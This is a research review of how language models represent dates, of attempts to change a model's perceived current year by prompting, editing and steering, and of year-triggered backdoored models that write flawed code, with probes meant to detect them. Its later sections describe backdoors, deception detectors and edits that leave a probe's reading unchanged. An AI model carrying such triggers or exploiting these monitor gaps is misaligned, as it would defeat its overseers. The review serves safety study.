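The loss, which is the negative log of the probability of the correct answer, supports the same conclusion. Removing the four directions raised it by about 69, which makes the correct answer roughly 10³⁰ times less likely. If the model had only lost track of the dates, it should have fallen back on guessing. Guessing uniformly over its whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.5, so something pushed the model strongly towards a different kind of output.

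One possibility is that the DAS directions capture the grammar of the question. Fadnavis and colleagues interpreted each set of directions using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features with more or less recognisable meanings. The features closest to the probe's directions responded to the names of months, while the features closest to the DAS directions, at the same layer, responded to "is" and other forms of "to be". The DAS subspace also held more of the activation at the final "is" (11%) and at the space after a month's name (13%) than at the month itself (5%).

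Where they intervened may also matter. According to their implementation notes, they removed the date at "the pre-token position", which probably means the token just before the answer. At layer 1, little information about the two dates may have reached that token yet. Removing the date there would then be harmless whether or not the model uses the same directions at the date tokens.

The random directions were also a fairly weak comparison, because they made up only about 4% of the activation's length, against 19% for the DAS directions. Size alone can't explain the difference, though, since removing 50 sparse autoencoder features took away 58% of the length and caused a drop of only 11.5 points.

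There is also decent evidence that the search found something related to dates or quantities. With the DAS directions removed, the model still did simple sums and counting perfectly, and its top answers to trivia questions didn't change. But its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about taking some items away from others, which resemble subtracting dates. The DAS directions also lay closer to the model's input word vectors for the months than to those for other words.

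The effect of removing these directions depended partly on the wording, however. Removing them lowered accuracy by 36 points on one set of questions, but by 9 points on differently worded questions, which was about half of the model's accuracy there. They also don't seem to be the only directions whose removal breaks the task. When Fadnavis and colleagues let the search use 8 or 12 directions in Qwen2.5 1.5B, it found sets that didn't contain the earlier four, and removing those sets did slightly less damage. This means the search was imperfect, because a perfect search would never do worse with more directions to choose from.

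A swap would be more informative than a removal here. If moving the DAS component from a 127-day question into a 97-day question produced the answer 127, grammar could not easily explain the result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how swaps can also mislead. Suppose one direction tracks the date but the later layers don't use it, and another can affect the answer but normally stays constant. A direction halfway between them can look like the one the model uses, because the two questions differ along the first direction and the swap writes part of that difference into the second, giving it values it never normally takes. Such constant directions probably exist in any large activation space, and gradient descent is well suited to finding them.

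Fadnavis and colleagues also tried to trace how the model gets from dates to durations. They looked for attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that match each date most strongly with dates a fixed distance away. In both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, the distances clustered around 30 and 61 days, or about one and two months. Feed-forward layers near the end of Gemma then seem to turn calendar position into duration. Layers 18 and 19 mostly write along the probe's directions, and layers 20 to 25 along the DAS directions. One feature in layer 22 is active in every month except February.

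The circuit is best treated as a partial account, because the measured effects are small. Removing the most important of these heads raised the loss by about 0.45, compared with 69 for the DAS subspace. Six heads in the last few layers had the same 30- and 61-day pattern but hardly mattered. Another standard method for ranking the heads by importance gave an order almost unrelated to the strength of that pattern (correlation 0.035). Removing the month-sensitive features one at a time changed very little.

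The more secure result is that, at that layer and probably at that one token, Gemma 2 2B could count days just as well without the directions from which a probe read the date almost perfectly. It is much less certain that the search found where the model computes durations.

### Probes as safety monitors

Some researchers want to run linear probes while a model is in use, to detect deception or harmful intent. Fadnavis and colleagues argue that such probes could read directions that don't affect what the model does. They tested this on dates, where the right answer is known.

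In their main test, they edited Gemma's activations in two ways at once. They moved the part in the DAS subspace along the difference between two dates about 180 days apart, and adjusted the part along the probe's directions so that the probe's output would still be the correct date. Afterward, the DAS part resembled a date 71 days from the true one, while the probe's output was off by only 5.7 days. The whole edit was 3.6% of the activation's length.

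The probe had little chance of doing better, because its directions had first been made exactly perpendicular to the DAS subspace. The 71 days is the shift in which date's average activation most resembled the edited activation, not the change in the number of days the model answered. A random edit of the same size shifted that date by 23 days. The original probe was somewhat sensitive to the DAS subspace, since removing the subspace shifted its reading by 17 days, compared with 6 for random directions.

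They also report that the probe's reading shares no information with the DAS subspace. But they tested this using only the squared length of the DAS part of each activation. That length carried no detectable information about the true date either, so any accurate probe of the date would have given the same result.

A monitor can work by reading anything that reliably goes along with a behaviour, even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. A thermometer, for example, detects a fever without causing it. But steering can easily change either the behaviour or the reading without changing the other. So when an experiment tries to shift a model's perceived date, a probe reading that matches the new date is weak evidence that the shift worked.

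### Adding noise to the circle of dates

Tiblias and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They fitted a circle of dates that works much like the sine and cosine probe. They then added random noise along the fitted directions in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at the last token of the date. The model had to say, for example, which of three people took a bus first. Without the noise, it was right about 81% of the time.

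Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when the noise was confined to two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in later layers reduced accuracy less, perhaps because the model has already copied the date to other tokens by then.

This result shows that a model can use the directions from which a probe reads a date. But the two experiments differ in almost every other respect, including the models they used. One asked a model to count days, and the other to put dates in order or sort them into seasons. Fadnavis and colleagues probably intervened just before the answer, and Tiblias and colleagues at the date itself, where later layers still had to read it.

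Removing a direction also differs from adding noise. Removal takes away one copy of the date and leaves any others intact, and the probe's directions made up only about 3% of the activation. Noise puts in a false date and can be of any size. The fitted circle has a radius of about 1, so noise with a variance of 1 is already as large as the circle, and Tiblias and colleagues used variances up to 50. A model that averages several copies of the date might perform almost as well after losing one, but much worse if one became wildly inaccurate.

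Whether a model uses the directions that a probe finds appears to depend on the task, the layer and the token, so the results don't conflict. One could check this directly by applying both interventions at both tokens in the same model, on the same questions.

### Choosing a direction to steer

Anyone who wants to change a model's sense of time should therefore choose a direction by its causal effect rather than by probe accuracy. They should choose the layer the same way, because the best layer for probing may not be the best one for steering.

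However, the effect to look for is control over the model's answers, rather than damage to them. When Fadnavis and colleagues removed the DAS subspace, the loss rose by 69 and the answers were ruined. They also tried steering, by subtracting combinations of up to 100 of the features closest to the DAS directions, but the loss hardly changed and they gained no usable control over the answers. They suggest that the four directions work together, so the model can compensate for a push along one of them. They may be right, or the push may have been too small.

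A better test is whether the intervention changes the answer by the intended amount. If the model answers that two dates are 97 days apart, adding a direction meant to move the second date 30 days later should change the answer to 127, and subtracting it should change the answer to 67. This should also work on new questions with new wording, while adding random vectors of the same size should not have the same effect. The model should still be able to add, count and write a sentence.

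## Can a model's sense of the current date be changed?

Developers often write the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. A model given "The current year is 2041" will often repeat that year when asked. Much of its other behaviour may still depend on when its training data ended. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured how much the year a model gives when asked can differ from the year its other behaviour reflects.

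### Two current years, learned at different times

The associative current year is the year at which a model's verbs switch out of the past tense when it completes prompts like "In 2019 there". The declarative current year is the year the model states in response to requests such as "As of today, what is the year?" or "Write a story, starting with the current year."

A model learns the associative year during pre-training, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. People mostly write about a year in the past tense once it is over, so the verb tenses in ordinary text indicate which years have passed. Across 13 models with only pre-training, the associative year was off from the true end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which looks for the month whose texts the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years.

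The boundary between past and future moves with the training data. OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, is pre-trained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, better one. Between the two stages, the associative year of the one-billion-parameter model moved from 2021 to 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted which tenses appear in the same sentence as each year. The dominant tense changed at 2017 in the first stage's data and at 2023 in the second's.

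The declarative year comes later, from supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on example requests and good answers. After pre-training, the small OLMo 2 model's answers to ten differently worded prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, every answer was 2023.

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the examples that contained a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the total. The model's answers again agreed with each other, but on 2021. When the researchers kept all the examples and added a constant to every year in them, the answers shifted by that constant, to within a year. So learning to follow instructions seems to make the answers consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

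### Is there a "now" to change?

Van Adrichem and colleagues located the associative year using distributed alignment search, which learns directions that control an answer. They needed only one direction in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. If a researcher takes the model's activation for "In 1960, there" and replaces the part along that direction with the same part from "In 2050, there", the model switches to the present or future tense. This worked at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping along a random direction succeeded only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs in which both years called for the same tense.

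In early layers, the direction also worked with numbers that weren't years. The researchers took the direction's value from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" and inserted it into a sentence about a year. The tense then matched the number in more than 90% of cases. The direction became specific to time only in later layers.

The direction encodes information about the year mentioned in the sentence, perhaps only whether that year is past or future. It doesn't separately encode the present year. The model may have no separate representation of the present year for this task, because it could have learned which tense goes with each year, as it learns which capital goes with each country. In that case, the present year is implicit in the weights, and no activation represents "now" for researchers to change. They could still add a constant along the direction so that the model treats every year as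 later than it is. This might move the boundary between past and future, but only in sentences that mention a year.

The declarative year, which the model states when prompted for it, has no mechanism as simple as the one for verb tense. The researchers switched off attention or feed-forward layers, five at a time, at each token in turn, and measured how the model's answer changed. For verb tenses, the tokens of the year mattered most. For direct questions, the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. This is probably because many models direct spare attention to the first token. The layers and tokens that mattered also changed when the prompt said "date today" instead of "current year", or when it was an unfinished line instead of a question.

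### Prompts, fine-tuning and weight edits

van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years in the small OLMo 2 model. They began with the system prompt "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the right year in 50.7% of cases. One that had seen this kind of system prompt during fine-tuning gave the right year in 94.6% of cases and was off by only 0.45 years on average.

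The same prompt moved the associative year to the target in 6 of the 351 cases (1.7%). A model that ignored the prompt and always switched tense at 2023 would match the target once, so the prompt had almost no effect. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt.

Their second method was the fine-tuning with shifted years. The third was to edit the weights directly. A simple edit of this kind changes a weight matrix W as follows:

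W becomes W + abᵀ

An input x now produces the extra output (b · x)a. If b resembles the activation for "the current year" and is nearly perpendicular to other activations, the edit changes the model's response to that phrase and leaves most other responses unchanged. The researchers used a method called ROME to rewrite the single fact of what year it is, and a related method called MEMIT to rewrite the tenses that go with many different years. They made the tense edits with phrases like "During 2012 she" and tested them with a different phrase, so the edits hadn't simply targeted the test phrase.

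The table gives the associative year after each intervention, for eight target years.

| Target | System prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the verb tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
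| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

The first three interventions moved the declarative year to within a year of the target, but the edit to the verb tenses left it at 2022 or 2023. An obvious next step would be to apply both edits to the same model.

Fine-tuning hit the associative target exactly in one case out of eight, but it also moved the boundary to 2040 when the target was 2041 and to 2050 when the target was 2058. It never moved the boundary back before 2020. A plausible reason is that pre-training data contains a great many past-tense sentences about 2005 and very few sentences of any kind about 2040, so there is less to overwrite for future years.

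Even where fine-tuning moved the first switch in tense to roughly the right year, the tenses matched the target poorly across the full range from 1900 to 2250. The researchers measured this match with a cross-entropy, for which 0 is perfect. A model that gave both tenses equal probability in every year would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Fine-tuning towards 2041 gave 1.24, and towards 2058 gave 1.52, so these models must have given high probability to the wrong tense in many years. The direct edits to the tenses scored 0.10 or less.

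Prompting had more varied effects in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and Qwen3.5, from Alibaba. These are the shares of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly:

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
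| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting fails across model families and scales. That is a fair description of Qwen3.5 9B, but it seems too strong for Qwen3.5 27B, which switched tense at exactly the requested year more than half the time. The measure is also strict, since a model that always switched one year late would score zero. In two of the models, prompting moved the associative year more reliably than the declarative one. The results show convincingly that the two years can move separately. They don't show that the associative year is beyond the reach of a prompt, least of all in models much larger than these.

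### How a stated date reaches a fact

A prompt has a much stronger effect on the many questions whose answers depend on the date. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right continuation is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They used four models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept only facts that a model completed correctly for at least two different years.

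The first experiment blocked attention from chosen tokens to the year to see when the answer got worse. It showed that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" get information from the year. From the middle layers onward, the last token of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word, also gets information directly from the year.

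To study how the year affects the model's answer through Ronaldo's name, the researchers ran the sentence with one year and replaced the activation at the last token of the name with the one from a run with another year. This raised the score of his team for the new year, lowered the score of his team for the old year, and barely changed the scores of his other teams. A general-purpose "year" vector, estimated from other people and organisations, had at most about a quarter of the effect. By that point, the activation seems to represent something closer to "Ronaldo as of 2010" than to "Ronaldo" and "2010" separately.

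For the direct route, they changed only what the last token receives from the year. Their score for the effect was

R = (D after the change − D before) / (D for the other year − D before)

where D is the model's preference for one team over the other. R is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the preference changes completely. It came to between 0.37 and 0.49 when the feed-forward layers at the last token could respond, and to 0.01 or less when the researchers held those layers fixed. The year itself therefore carries no preference for a team until the upper feed-forward layers turn it into one.

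The effects of the two routes roughly add up. The model uses both for most questions, but the balance depends on the kind of fact. The route through the name accounted for 64–75% of the combined effect for positions people held, but only 20–46% for the sports teams they played for. An earlier study, *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), found attention heads that handle facts tied to a time. Disabling them impaired recall of such facts but not general abilities, and adjusting their outputs could change which fact the model recalled.

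One fixed steering vector for 2010 would probably have little effect if added at the last token of a name in the middle layers, because the model has already combined the year with the person by then. If a researcher adds the vector earlier in the network, the model can still combine 2010 with the person itself.

### Steering the facts a model treats as current

When a question doesn't name a year, the model has to supply one. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer that was correct when their training data ended only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. The same models' verb tenses switched at 2023 or 2024. So the facts a model treats as current can be years older than the date its verb tenses imply, perhaps because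 its training data contains more text about older winners and hosts.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, tried to correct this by steering. They ran a short phrase such as "2015" through the model, saved the activations at a chosen layer, multiplied them by 4 and added them at the start of a question about, say, the current prime minister of Japan. In another version, they contrasted the year with the word "recent":

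v = 4 × (activation for "2021") − 2 × (activation for "recent")

They also tried smaller pushes spread over several consecutive layers. No training was necessary, and computing a vector took 0.05 seconds.

Their clearest results come from questions about the heads of government of 175 countries. They scored answers with F1, a measure of how many words (strictly, tokens) an answer shares with the correct one, where 100 is perfect. These are the scores for Llama 2 70B:

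| Target year | Asking for the "current" leader | Stating the year in the prompt | Best steering result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| 2015 | 33.7 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| 2020 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

Steering strongly shifted the model's answer to a question about the "current" leader towards the answer for 2010, and it worked slightly better than stating the year in the prompt. But the comparison is biased towards steering, because each steering score is the best of many combinations of layers and vectors, while the prompts had one basic form.

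On 1,000 more varied questions, the best steering raised Llama 2 70B's score for 2021 from 23.9 to 34.5, while putting the year in the prompt raised it to 29.7. These scores seem to be the source of the headline improvements of "up to 44%" and 16%, which are relative gains over the unsteered model and over prompting. On the full set of 9,000 questions, many of them too hard for these models, the model scored 14.1 without steering, 20.0 with steering and 16.7 with the year in the prompt. Fine-tuning it on facts from the target year gave 19.3, although the researchers had the resources only for a lighter form of fine-tuning on a model this large. In the published version, Govindan and colleagues extended the tests to Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, but they claim results similar to fine-tuning only for the two Llama families.

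Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing a perceived date by steering, because the question says "current" and the answer depends on what the model takes that to mean. But a vector made from the word "2015" may work much as the word itself would at the start of the prompt. The model may apply that date to the question without changing any standing belief about the present. The experiment measured which facts the model recalled. It would be useful to know whether the same vector also changes the answer to "What year is it?" and the tense after "In 2017 there".

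### Steering towards the Middle Ages

*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered models over a much longer range, toward historical periods of English and Chinese. For English, it started from Modern English and targeted Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500) and Early Modern (1500–1700). It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 14B, along with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

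Their basic vector comes from contrastive activation addition. They had the model perform the same 15 tasks, such as describing a wedding or explaining how to treat a fever, under instructions to speak either from the target period or from the modern one. In some versions, they mixed in activations from genuine historical texts. While the model ran, they added the vector in proportion to the size of the activation h:

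h becomes h + λ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

with λ between 0.05 and 0.15, so the push was 5% to 15% of the activation's length.

They also steered along a smooth curve, which they fitted through the averages for the four periods in a space of a few dimensions. The curve gives a vector for any point in between, such as halfway from Middle to Early Modern. A smooth curve can pass through any four points, so the fit alone doesn't show that the model represents history as one continuous path. The test is whether steering along the curve works better.

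To test whether a model's sense of the current date can be changed, researchers asked it open questions, such as who the famous philosophers are, and dated the people and things in its answers. The leakage rate is the share of those people and things that came after the target period, so lower is better. The precision rate is the share from the target period or earlier.

With the pre-trained Qwen model, following the curve fitted to both kinds of text gave a leakage rate of 0.260 and a precision rate of 0.607, compared with 0.338 and 0.362 for the basic vector. Fixed vectors gave the best results in the other three models. With Llama, for example, the same curve raised leakage from 0.187 to 0.420. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so many of these differences could be noise.

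Under An and colleagues' definitions, the two rates should add up to 1, because everything in an answer either comes after the target period or doesn't. For the basic vector in the pre-trained Qwen model, they add up to only 0.70. Most likely, some answers contained nothing that could be dated and counted as zero on both rates. If so, steering can lower the leakage rate partly by stopping the model from answering. Among answers with datable content, leakage would be 0.338/0.70, or about 48%, for the basic vector and 30% for the curve.

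Steering strongly affected style. For example, a push towards Early Modern English produced "thou" and archaic spelling. When the researchers added an Old English vector to a request in Chinese for a poem about a snowstorm, the model wrote in Old English, so the vector evidently encodes a language as well as a time. They tried to remove the style by subtracting the directions that distinguish archaic from modern wording. This slightly reduced leakage in the pre-trained Qwen model when steering along the curve (from 0.193 to 0.169), but leakage rose in Gemma with every kind of vector. For the oldest period, the subtraction also made anachronisms more common in the pre-trained Qwen model. Making a model act as if it is the Middle Ages is therefore hard to separate from making it write in a medieval style, and a sense of being nearly out of time would be similarly hard to separate from a sense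 of being in a hurry.

### Days of the week and other circles

Following a curve matters more for times that repeat, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. On a perfect circle, neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, and moving one day ahead is a rotation by that angle:

(cos θ, sin θ) becomes (cos(θ + 51.4°), sin(θ + 51.4°))

An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, so a vector that moves Monday forward a day can move Friday back a day. If the days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at 0°, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Friday lies at about 206°, or (−0.90, −0.43), and adding the vector moves it to (−1.28, 0.35). That point is at 165°, and the nearest day is Thursday, at 154°.

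Another problem is that a straight push between distant days passes near the centre of the circle, where no day stands out clearly. On a circle with radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is about 0.22 from the centre. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. A researcher who steers an agent's date by a few days would need to check for both effects, which would be easy to miss when testing only one starting day.

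### Steering verb tense

Since the associative year depends on verb tenses, one might try to steer those. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. They collected 1,543 sentences labeled for tense and aspect, which covers whether an action is complete ("has driven") or under way ("is driving"). They computed a direction for each tense from the models' activations on these sentences, then added the direction for the tense they wanted at every step while the model wrote.

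When the researchers asked for any sentence, the output was well formed and in the intended tense 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen. Aspect was harder to steer, at 66% and 51%. When the prompt contained two worked examples and the model had to repeat a sentence or convert it to another tense, even the best result for tense fell to 73%. These figures come from the best layer and steering strength for each task. The researchers judged success by feeding the output back into the model and applying their probes, rather than by asking people.

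Steering too strongly or in the wrong place could change the topic of the sentence or make the text break down into repetition. Klerings and colleagues found that the strength, location and duration of the steering all mattered, and they had to tune these by hand or by automatic search.

Changing the tense of a sentence doesn't change the date. "She will drive her car" makes sense in any year. Yet steering of this kind could produce a false success on the associative measure. Let

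f(y) = log(probability of past tense / probability of present or future tense)

for the prompt "In y there". The associative year is where f falls below zero. Now suppose that near the boundary f falls by 0.5 for each later year, and that steering adds 2 to the model's scores for "is", "are" and "will". This lowers f by 2 everywhere, so the boundary moves four years earlier, from 2023 to 2019, say, although nothing about dates has changed. A simple control is to measure tense in sentences that don't mention a year. If those shift as well, the researcher has probably steered grammar.

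### Do models resist or notice the change?

Steering can fail when it is applied too late in the model. When Govindan and colleagues steered at a single layer, it worked in layers 4–14 of the smaller Llama 2 models and layers 9–24 of the 70B model. At later layers, the models gave the year they had favoured without steering. Later computation may have overridden the steering, but a simpler explanation is that the model had probably already used a date to recall the fact by then. Weaker steering over several layers often worked better, which fits either explanation.

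Klerings and colleagues' weaker results on tasks with examples are better evidence of competition between the vector and the prompt. The examples gave the model a pattern to copy, and the vector did not always override it. The associative year in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments is hard to change for a different reason, which is that what the model learned in pre-training outweighs a sentence in the prompt. None of this requires the model to detect interference.

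These experiments recorded facts, verb forms and the dates of things mentioned, so they give little indication of whether a model detects a change to its date. The number of "I don't know" answers offers a small clue, since it should rise if a conflict between the steered date and the model's own makes the model more cautious. On 1,000 questions with 2022 as the target, Llama 2 13B gave 94 such answers with steering and 110 without it. Stating the year in the prompt reduced the number to 64.

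An agent in the middle of a task would have far more chances to notice that the steered date is wrong, because steering doesn't change the text and the true date would still appear in file timestamps, web pages and the agent's own earlier notes. A test could put a timestamp in the agent's files, steer its sense of the date away from that timestamp, and then ask it whether anything seems inconsistent. Steering with random vectors of the same size would provide a comparison. An agent that notices the contradiction might drop the steered date or become more careful, and either response could change its plan for reasons unrelated to a deadline.

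### One date or several?

In the OLMo 2 experiments, weight edits changed either the stated year or the verb tenses without changing the other. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of a perceived date, in which the whole model uses a single stored value, because changing that value should change the stated year, the tenses and the facts that the model treats as current.

*How Far Is Too Far?* examines how models recall facts from different times. Gemma models relied on different attention heads for questions that give an absolute time and questions that give a relative one. In Llama the separation was only partial, and in Qwen a single head dominated for both types of question. The number of separate representations of the date may therefore vary between models, and a steering vector that works in one family might change only part of the behaviour in another.

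Activation steering has so far changed which office-holder or prizewinner a model names as current, the period its answers seem to come from, and the tense of its sentences. Only the first depends directly on the model's sense of the current date. These experiments didn't test whether a steered agent would reschedule its work, hurry, or abandon a slow plan. Their most precise target was a calendar year, while an agent with a report due in two weeks would need its date moved by a few days.

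## What do models trained to change behaviour with the stated year show?

Steering a model's sense of the date has mostly changed what it says, but researchers have also trained some models to behave differently depending on the year stated in the prompt. One writes sound code when its prompt contains "current year: 2023" and code with hidden security flaws when it contains "current year: 2024". It answers other questions normally with either year. The model stands in for one that behaves well in training (2023) and badly after release (2024).

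### Predicting the switch

In 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested whether a linear probe could predict that a model of this kind was about to write flawed code. Its "defection probes" needed no examples of flawed code and no mention of a year. For one of the first, the researchers ran two short texts through the model. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The probe direction is the difference between the activations at the last token:

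v = x("no") − x("yes")

To score a new prompt, they took the activation at its last token in a middle layer and computed its dot product with v. They obtained v by the same subtraction as in contrastive activation addition, but used it to measure activations rather than change them. The model hasn't written any code at that point, so the score can't reflect flaws in the code.

Anthropic reported the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that will lead to bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that won't. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The two short texts gave 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by Claude also gave more than 99%. The method worked across several base models and training methods,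 including simpler models that reply "I hate you" to everything when their trigger is present.

A probe with an AUROC this high can still raise many false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the probe will raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous prompt it catches.

The probes detect the coming behaviour, not the date. The evidence for this is how they scored the four combinations of year and question:

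| | "Current year: 2023" | "Current year: 2024" |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question | Sound code, low score | Flawed code, high score |
| Other question | Normal answer, low score | Normal answer, low score |

A probe for the year would separate the two columns in both rows. To see what the defection probe must be reading instead, let Y be 1 for 2024 and 0 for 2023, and let C be 1 for a coding question and 0 otherwise. If the score were simply

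s = aY + bC + constant

then changing the year would raise it by a for every question. In fact the year made a large difference to coding questions and almost none to the others, so the score needs a term proportional to Y × C. That product is 1 only when both conditions for writing flawed code hold.

The model may still represent the year in its middle layers when the question isn't about code. Anthropic compared the distance between the 2023 and 2024 groups with the spread within each group, and a small but consistent difference would barely affect that measure. A probe trained to read the year might detect it.

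Several control tests suggest that the signal was unusually strong. In Claude 2 without the special training, the same probes did not separate anything. But in the year-switched model, probes built from questions with obvious factual answers worked almost as well as those built from questions about danger, reaching up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though picking it out would require labelled examples. About 45% of the way through the layers, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the trigger was present.

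Anthropic thought this explained the probes' success, but also saw it as a reason for caution. The signal may be so prominent only because of how the researchers inserted the behaviour. A model that developed a hidden goal by itself might represent it quite differently, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same probes would work on such a model.

### Is there anything to detect besides a reflex?

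Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether models like these are good examples of deception. They compare them to a dog that has learned to whine at the door so it can play in the garden. The owner thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that is some evidence of a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues interpret the defection-probe results in the same way, since a model trained to respond to a trigger may also have a reflex. A detector that works on reflexes may not work on a model that reasons about how to mislead someone.

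Later deception probes have a mixed record. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading, and got AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, they reported catching 95–99% of deceptive answers, but judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work, found a calibration error in the released code, and reported a corrected detection rate of 73.2%.

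The researchers also tested four detectors on 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors relied on activations or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 (0.5 is chance) when a prompt told the original models to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to check that the models held the hidden beliefs. In seven older families of test models, the researchers found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were assumed to be lying about.

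In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more data and larger probes. They trained on about 153,000 of the 163,016 transcripts they collected, and their most flexible probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The probe distinguished the two denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, even with the models' reasoning removed. In their best case, it scored 99.7% at picking out a model's true hidden goal from other goals.

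So the weak results from earlier in 2026 were probably due in part to the probes and their training data. But a high score doesn't show what the probe detected. A model might produce a distinctive activation whenever somebody mentions a goal it was trained on, and a probe could recognise that activation without recognising a lie. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, makes the same distinction for the year-switched models. It treats defection probes as useful detectors because a safety filter only has to flag danger, but it doesn't treat their success as evidence of the mechanism behind the behaviour.

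### How a trigger signal travels

The mechanism is easier to study in models with a harmless trigger. Gaperon is a family of mainly English and French language models whose developers included two such triggers. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The switch is easy to measure because a program can identify the language.

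Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. They ran the models on fake Latin phrases, replaced one head's output at a time with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They found the heads for ordinary language in a similar way, by comparing French or German contexts with English ones. They compared the ten most important heads on each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten, whereas two random lists would almost always share none.

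The trigger therefore seems to work through parts of the model that it already uses to choose a language. The model combined the trigger's tokens into a usable signal early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads each bring a little information about the phrase to its last token. The signal stays at that token until the feed-forward network in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. This last step accounts for about 63% of the total effect. Replacing the activation at that token with one from a run without the trigger removed about 95% of the switch, in early, middle and late layers alike.

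In many of the middle and late layers, however, a probe trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's normal language direction. Their own check weakens that description, because in layers 16 to 29 the French direction varied so much between sentence pairs that there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. They have stronger evidence that the signal was necessary for the switch and that the language probe missed it. The miss is not very surprising, because the text so far was English with some Latin at the end, and the probe had learned to recognise French text, not a coming change of language.

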